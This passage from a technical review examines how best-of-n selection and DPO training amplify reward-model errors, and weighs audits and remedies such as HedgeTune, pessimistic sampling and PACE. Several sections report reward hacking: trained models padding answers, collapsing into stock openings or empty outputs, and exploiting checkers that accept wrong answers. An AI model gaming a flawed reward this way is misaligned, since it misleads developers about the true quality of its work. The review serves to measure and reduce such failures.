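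The experiments do give evidence against a fourth explanation, that the highest-scored responses are badly overrated. Xiao and colleagues kept the lowest-scored of five responses as the rejected one and took the highest-scored response from larger and larger pools as the chosen one. Performance on AlpacaEval 2 improved up to 200 samples, except for a slight drop between 100 and 200 for the instruction-tuned Llama. When they chose with a different reward model, Skywork, performance also improved and then leveled off. However, a language model judges AlpacaEval 2, and if it has the same biases as the reward models, some overrating would not show up in the results.

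All three explanations for the rejected side remain possible. The low training loss for best-versus-worst pairs is consistent with each of them, because a model can quickly learn to separate two kinds of text whether or not the labels are right. Distinguishing between the explanations would require having an independent judge check the labels, testing whether the trained model can still rank middling responses, and measuring how probable the rejected texts were before training.

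### Which side of the pair matters more

Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen response matters much more than the rejected one, which seems to conflict with these results. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to grade responses to each prompt and sorted five of them from best to worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on different pairings. The table gives the trained model's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for UltraFeedback prompts. Before training, the win rate was 12.7%.

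| Position of the response that varies | Best response chosen, this one rejected | This response chosen, worst one rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Best | – | 36.5% |
| Second-best | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Middle | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| Second-worst | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Worst | 36.5% | – |

Replacing the chosen response changed the result by up to 10.7 points, while replacing the rejected one changed it by only 2.9. In another comparison that kept the chosen responses the same, widening the quality gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

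The two studies are compatible. In the tests with 400 samples, Xiao and colleagues also found that the choice of rejected response made little difference, as long as its score was between μ − 2σ and the average. The large drop came from using the lowest-scoring of several hundred responses, and the worst of five rarely scores that low. Pan and colleagues also took their responses from several sources rather than one model's pool.

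This suggests that, for ordinary pool sizes, errors among the chosen responses are more serious than errors among the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues support this with a theoretical result that DPO is nearly the same as fine-tuning on the chosen responses when the rejected responses are fresh samples from the model in training and β is small. When they tested this on UltraFeedback, the two methods reached 37.6% and 35.8%. But they measured quality with a reward model's score, so they can't show what happens when a chosen response scores well but is poor.

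### Over-optimisation without a reward model in the loop

A model can also learn too much from a fixed set of pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. The experiments trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven settings of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

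As the models moved further from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak constraints, the best results came after about a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest was more robust, especially with IPO. The training loss had almost no relation to the win rate, so it was little help in finding the peak.

These pairs came from human comparisons, so a classifier's errors didn't cause the decline. But the results suggest which systematic errors a model will learn. Length explained more of the variation in how much training had raised a response's probability when the model was smaller, or when a strong constraint left it little room to change. Models with limited capacity seem to rely more on simple features such as length, which is also one of the features that classifiers most often overrate. Correcting for length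 during training didn't prevent over-optimisation.

One cause is that DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities in each pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one pair preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. The loss is at its minimum whenever A and B have gained or lost probability equally. This can happen if the model splits the probability evenly between them or moves nearly all of it to C, which never appears in the data. Contradictory labels therefore cancel as a preference but leave the total probability of A and B undetermined.

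Pan and colleagues prove that a DPO update doesn't change the probability of a response that isn't in the data. This can't hold exactly for a real language model, since its responses share parameters and their probabilities must add up to 1. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Gui and colleagues observed the same problem in language models trained on the best and worst of eight samples. Training with IPO alone could lower the probability of both responses, as long as the rejected one fell further, and the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Best-of-8 selection itself barely changed the average length, but models trained with DPO or IPO to a comparable win rate gave responses nearly twice as long. Adding a small fine-tuning term for the best response largely prevented this.

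In these experiments, the same reward model ranked the samples and scored the results, so the labels contained no errors by that model's standard. A model that pads its answers after DPO hasn't necessarily learned to do so from labels that overrate some feature.

Mislabeled pairs can also gain influence as training goes on. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is β times the difference between the chosen response's log-ratio and the rejected response's. Suppose 99% of pairs are labeled correctly and have m = 4, while the other 1% are labeled incorrectly and have m = −1. The weights are 0.018 and 0.73, so the mislabeled 1% gets 29% of the total weight. Stopping early limits this effect, but it doesn't remove systematic errors, which the model may learn early because they follow a simple pattern.

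### Repeated rounds with the same classifier

Many developers sample from the updated model and select again, often with the same classifier. If each new model copies the distribution of winners perfectly, then after one round of best-of-n, a response falls below quantile $u$ of the original score distribution with probability $u^n$. The next winner falls below $u$ only if all n new samples do, which has probability $(u^n)^n = u^{n^2}$. After k rounds, the model therefore matches best-of-$n^k$ from the original model.

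The table shows this for pools of five, when a flaw appears in 0.1% of the original responses and always gets the highest score.

| Round | Equivalent single pool | KL divergence (nats) | Responses with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 25 | 2.3 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 125 | 3.8 | 12% |
| 4 | 625 | 5.4 | 46% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 7.0 | 96% |

Five rounds use only 25 samples per prompt but apply as much selection pressure as one round with 3,125. The flaw is so rare at first that a random sample of 100 responses would contain no examples of it 90% of the time. Errors specific to one wording build up much less, because each round produces new wordings with new errors. Real models copy the selected responses imperfectly, so these numbers are only a guide.

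Reinforcement learning with a fixed checker resembles a long series of small rounds, and experiments there show a similar pattern. In one test by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Within about 50 steps, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to almost 100%. Nearly every answer then got the same reward, and learning stalled. The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the feature that triggered the checker's error and how much reward that feature brought. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome, since even a rare error could lead to total collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time.

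Similar failures have occurred without planted errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that overrated stock openings. Eventually, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

A fixed classifier can also become less accurate as the model improves, because better models make more convincing mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. But the study compared different models rather than following one model through training.

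Updating the classifier between rounds can reduce over-optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that, in simulations with a gold-standard reward model, over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the retrained reward models came closer to the gold standard. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained. Starting each round from the original model was the most robust approach, but it limited how far the model could improve.

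## How can the errors in selected data be measured and reduced?

Trusted ratings are too expensive to collect for every sample, but collecting them for a few hundred prompts is enough to show how a classifier's errors change with pool size. These measurements also help in choosing a remedy, since some remedies stop rare, badly overrated responses from being selected but do nothing about common padding.

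### An audit, step by step

1. Draw 450 prompts at random from those used to build the data. Sample 200 responses to each and score them all with the classifier.
2. Pick several pool sizes, such as 2, 5, 16, 100 and 200. For each size n, take n of a prompt's 200 responses at random and set aside the best-of-n and the worst-of-n. Also set aside two random responses per prompt as a baseline.
3. Remove the scores, shuffle the responses and give them to an independent judge who doesn't know how each was picked. The judge rates true quality and marks any fault of interest, such as an invented citation.
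4. For each n, calculate the fault's enrichment among the best-of-n and among the worst-of-n, using the random responses to estimate its frequency in the pool.
5. For each n, calculate the misordering rate from the judge's ratings and compare it with the rate for the random pairs, ordered by the classifier.

Using the same 200 responses for every pool size saves ratings, because one rating can often be used for two pool sizes. For example, a random 100 of the 200 include the overall winner half the time. If the recipe has filters, such as a minimum score gap, the developer should compute the rates with and without them, because filters also change which prompts enter the data.

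The number of prompts depends on the difference that the audit has to detect. To tell a misordering rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each set needs about

$$m=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

pairs, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. For 5% and 10%, that is about 435 pairs at each pool size. Checking one dataset against a fixed limit of 5% takes only about 185.

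These figures assume a judge who never makes a mistake. A judge who reverses 10% of pairs at random would report 14% of pairs as misordered when the true rate is 5%, and 18% when it is 10%. The gap shrinks from five points to four and the reported rates vary more between samples, so the audit needs about 1,320 pairs per set. If the judge's error rate $r$ is known, the developer can recover the true rate by subtracting $r$ from the reported rate and dividing by $1-2r$. Estimating $r$ requires a second, more careful rating of some pairs. In the human evaluation by Rao and colleagues, only one mathematician rated each solution, so we can't tell how often the evaluators would have disagreed.

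Enrichment is harder to estimate precisely for rare faults. If a fault appears in 10% of 450 random responses and 25% of 450 winners, the estimated enrichment is 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8 to 3.4. But if it appears in only 1% of responses, the random sample will contain four or five examples, and that alone makes the enrichment uncertain by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction. If a program can detect the fault, as with a stock phrase, the developer can count it in all 90,000 sampled responses instead.

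### Why accuracy on ordinary responses is not enough

Developers usually test a classifier on ordinary responses, but few of those resemble the winners of a large pool. A test set can be reweighted to match the winners, by giving a response at score quantile $u$ the weight $n\,u^{n-1}$. Most of the weight then falls on a few responses. The average squared weight is $n^2/(2n-1)$, so M ordinary responses carry about as much information as

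$$M\,\frac{2n-1}{n^2}$$

actual winners. A test set of 1,000 responses is worth 360 winners for pools of five, 121 for pools of 16 and only 20 for pools of 100.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled 1,000 answers to a school maths problem about three people's laundry. The reward model gave its highest score to a long step-by-step solution that mixed up two people's laundry and got 50 pounds instead of 100. On another problem, it ranked a short, correct answer 976th out of 1,000. A random test set would probably contain neither response and so miss both errors.

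### Why the judge needs different training data

A judge trained on the same comparisons as the classifier can make the same mistakes, so it can overrate the same samples that the classifier wrongly ranks highly. In the earlier worked case, quality and classifier error each have a standard deviation of 1 point. Suppose the judge shares half of the error variance. The sample the classifier ranks first out of five is, on average, 0.82 points better than the average sample, but the judge would rate it 1.23 points better. With 100 samples, the true gain is 1.77 points and the judge's estimate would be 2.66. Collecting more ratings from the same judge would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

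A model that labelled the classifier's training data is unsuitable for the same reason. Using a model with different training data doesn't guarantee a reliable check either, since two models can learn the same shortcut from separate datasets. The safest check is to have people rate part of the sample, especially the winners from the largest pools. In the mathematics study, both judge models found far fewer false positives than the human evaluators did.

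### Selecting less strongly

The simplest remedy is a smaller pool. If an audit shows that quality peaks at 16 samples, drawing 100 wastes compute and makes the data worse. Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune for finding the peak. It needs a set of responses with both classifier scores and trusted ratings. The procedure converts the scores to quantiles and looks for the n at which

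$$\int_0^1 \bar q(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

where $\bar q(u)$ is average true quality at quantile $u$. The left side is the rate at which the winner's quality changes with n, so it is zero at the peak.

HedgeTune can also tune β in soft best-of-n, which draws the winner with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta s)$. In the invented pool of four responses from the first section, strict selection picks B, whose true quality is 6.0 and whose score is 1.5 points too high. With β = 1, soft selection picks B 71% of the time and A, the truly best response, 26% of the time. Average quality rises to 6.2 and the average error falls to 0.9.

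That pool makes soft selection look better than it is, because its top-scored response was not the best one. In the Gaussian model, soft selection always lowers the selected response's quality, by the same proportion as its error. It helps only if average quality declines near the top of the score range. This fits Aminian and colleagues' finding that softening helps most when the reward model is poor. Their theory shows that when over-optimisation occurs, some value of β does better than strict best-of-n with the same number of samples.

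Khalaf and colleagues measured the gain from soft selection with an artificial classifier. They sampled 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the classifier perfect except in the top 5% of scores, where a higher score meant lower quality. When choosing from about 50 samples, soft selection with the best β gave 10% more true reward than strict best-of-n. A pool of 50 contains at least one response from that top 5% about 92% of the time.

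They also trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters, on comparisons labelled by a larger one, in some cases with 25% label noise. When quality rose and then fell, soft selection could keep it at its peak. When a reward model was wrong from the start, the best β was zero, which means picking at random. They tested only the selection of responses to show a user and did not train a model on the results.

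HedgeTune assumes that quality changes direction at most once as n grows, which isn't always true, and it can't find a fault so rare that no rated response contains it. Weaker selection also leaves systematic errors in place. In the Gaussian model, for example, a learner with enough pairs overvalues length as much as the classifier does, whatever the pool size. The recipe that rejects a sample about two standard deviations below the mean, instead of the lowest-scored one, changes only the rejected response, so it doesn't remove such a preference from the chosen responses.

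### Penalising unusual responses

The other way to deal with rare overrated responses is to keep drawing large pools but distrust high scores for responses unlike the model's usual output. Huang and colleagues do this with a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It looks for a new distribution $\pi'$ with high scores but subtracts a penalty for making any response much more probable than it was under the original model $\pi$. Such a rule maximises

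$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}[s(x,y)]-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\!\left[\frac{\pi'(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$\frac{\pi'(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s(x,y)-c}{\gamma}\right)$$

with the cut-off $c$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Huang and colleagues approximate this distribution by rejection sampling, which draws responses from the model and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score.

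The multiplier has a maximum that doesn't depend on the number of samples. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.55 and the top response becomes 4.5 times as likely. A flaw that appears in 1% of responses and always gets the highest scores would appear in 4.4% of the selected responses, compared with 63% for best-of-100. But if the top-scoring 1% were excellent instead of flawed, they would also make up only 4.4% of the selected responses.

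Huang and colleagues prove that their method achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee, up to constants, and doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows. On GSM8K with the OASST reward model, the method's accuracy levelled off, while that of best-of-n declined. Yu and colleagues object that the method is too cautious, because it treats all unusual responses alike and rarely beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

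Yu and colleagues instead estimate how unfamiliar each response is to the reward model. They train a small network on ordinary responses to predict the reward model's internal features. The network's prediction error is larger for responses unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the score. A more accurate predictor made selection worse, apparently because it could also predict the features of unusual responses.

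They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model on three sets of reasoning problems. They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K training problems. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best pool size | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model, 512 samples | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
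| Reward model with penalty, 512 samples | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, 512 samples | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty adds 9.6 points at 512 samples, but a better pool size would have recovered 7.8 of them without it. On the two harder sets, picking the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model's score worked better than combining familiarity with the score. The scores made selection worse on those sets, and a penalty could only limit the harm.

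Some of the gain may also come from formatting. The problems required the final number on a marked line, and the long laundry solution lacked the marker. The penalty moved that solution from first place to 996th and moved the short, correct answer to the other problem from 976th to first. Preferring familiar responses therefore also favors answers in the expected format, which may help less with open-ended writing.

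Neither method was used to build training data in these experiments. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, did test their penalty that way. They choose the response with the highest value of

$$s(x,y)+w\,\frac1n\sum_{y'}\mathrm{sim}(y,y')$$

where the sum runs over the pool, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how close two responses are in meaning and $w$ is the weight on similarity. A response unlike the rest of its pool needs a higher score to win. They measure similarity by the angle between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

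They sampled 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, used this rule to choose the preferred response, and took the lowest-scored response as the rejected one. The scores came from the OASST reward model, and a separate reward model, Eurus, was used to evaluate the models trained on these pairs with DPO. On all three sets of prompts, these models scored higher than models trained on ordinary best-versus-worst pairs. On one set, AlpacaFarm, all the versions that used 128 samples scored between roughly 1,300 and 1,340 on Eurus's scale, while a model trained on random pairs scored 1,140, so the penalty added little there compared with the gain from ordinary best-versus-worst selection. No human raters checked the results, so any bias that OASST and Eurus share would not show up.

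The best weight varied from 0.05 to 20 across datasets and reward models. Tuning it requires trusted ratings, though about ten prompts were enough to beat plain best-of-n. Yu and colleagues call the method impractical because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool size, a drawback Jinnai and colleagues also acknowledge. For the similarity measure used here, however, a sample's average similarity to the pool can be computed with one comparison to the pool's mean embedding (after scaling each embedding to length 1), so computation need only grow in proportion to the pool size.

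All three penalties target responses that are rare under the model. A fault that appears in 10% of responses, such as a needless closing summary, is common enough that the penalties have little effect on it. Jinnai and colleagues also still reject the lowest-scored response, so the rejected response in a pair can still be a good answer.

### Adding a second classifier

Averaging several classifiers reduces the errors they don't share. If each has error variance $\sigma_e^2$ and any two have errors with correlation $\rho$, the average of k classifiers has error variance

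$$\sigma_e^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding more classifiers does not reduce the part $\rho\,\sigma_e^2$. The table gives the reliability of the average when each classifier alone has a reliability of 0.5.

| Correlation between errors | 1 classifier | 4 classifiers | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Four classifiers with independent errors would raise the quality gain from best-of-5 by about a quarter, from 0.82 to 1.04 points. Four copies of one model, trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points, would probably give a gain much closer to the one in the bottom row. This is consistent with experiments in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023), where ensembles of reward models mitigated reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

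A cheaper option is to have a second classifier check only the selected pairs and discard those it would order the other way. It scores two responses per prompt instead of the whole pool, so it can be a larger model. Suppose the first classifier overrates responses with a certain flaw, and 63% of its selected pairs are misordered as a result, as in the earlier example with 100 samples. If the second classifier accepts 25% of the misordered pairs and 95% of the correct ones, 31% of the remaining pairs are misordered. If the second classifier also overrates responses with that flaw, it accepts all the misordered pairs and the share rises slightly, to 64%. The developer can measure both acceptance rates in an audit before paying to check the whole dataset.

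### Correcting failures instead of searching for passes

On hard mathematics problems, a larger pool of samples yields more answers that pass the checker, but many of them are false positives. Rao and colleagues' method, PACE, avoids large pools by sampling only two solutions per problem. If one passes and one fails, they form a pair. If both pass, the method drops the problem. If both fail, the model receives one failed solution and the correct final answer, and writes a corrected solution.

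A model that knows the answer can invent reasoning to reach it. To catch this, PACE removes the final answer from the corrected solution and has the model complete it. PACE keeps the correction only if the model reaches the reference answer again. The correction then becomes the chosen response, and a failed attempt becomes the rejected one. The two texts have an average similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means identical. Such pairs may also teach fewer irrelevant habits, because the two solutions probably differ less in style than two independent samples do.

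Rao and colleagues tested the method on training data, using four rounds of DPO. The Llama model averaged 22.2% accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 20.7% for pairs from pools of 16. The larger Qwen model gained 0.7 points over pools of 16, and the smaller one lost 0.3. The Llama model gained only half a point over ordinary pairs from pools of two, no more than the standard deviation across random seeds. The method's clearest advantage is its shorter processing time, which for the Llama model was about a fifth of the time for pools of 16.

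The Llama model's accuracy fell to 21.0% without the check on corrected solutions, and to 18.0% when the model was given the correct answer but not its own failed attempt.

PACE also worked in the test with false reference answers, where solutions matched a false reference 4.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% for pools of 16. After four rounds, accuracy was 20.4% with PACE and 19.1% with pools of 16. But accuracy was higher with pools of 16 in each of the first three rounds and reached 20.8% in the third, so a developer who stopped there would have had slightly better accuracy without PACE.

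PACE needs a reference answer for every problem, which rules it out for most open-ended writing. Its corrections can also reach the right answer through unsound reasoning, the kind of error it was meant to reduce. The check may miss this because the same model writes the correction and completes it during the check, and the reasoning may already reveal the answer. One published correction reaches the right answer, √5, even though it changes the expression it is evaluating partway through. The mathematicians rated only sampled solutions, so the share of corrections with unsound reasoning is unknown. PACE writes corrections only when both attempts have failed, which tends to happen on the hard problems where false positives were most common.
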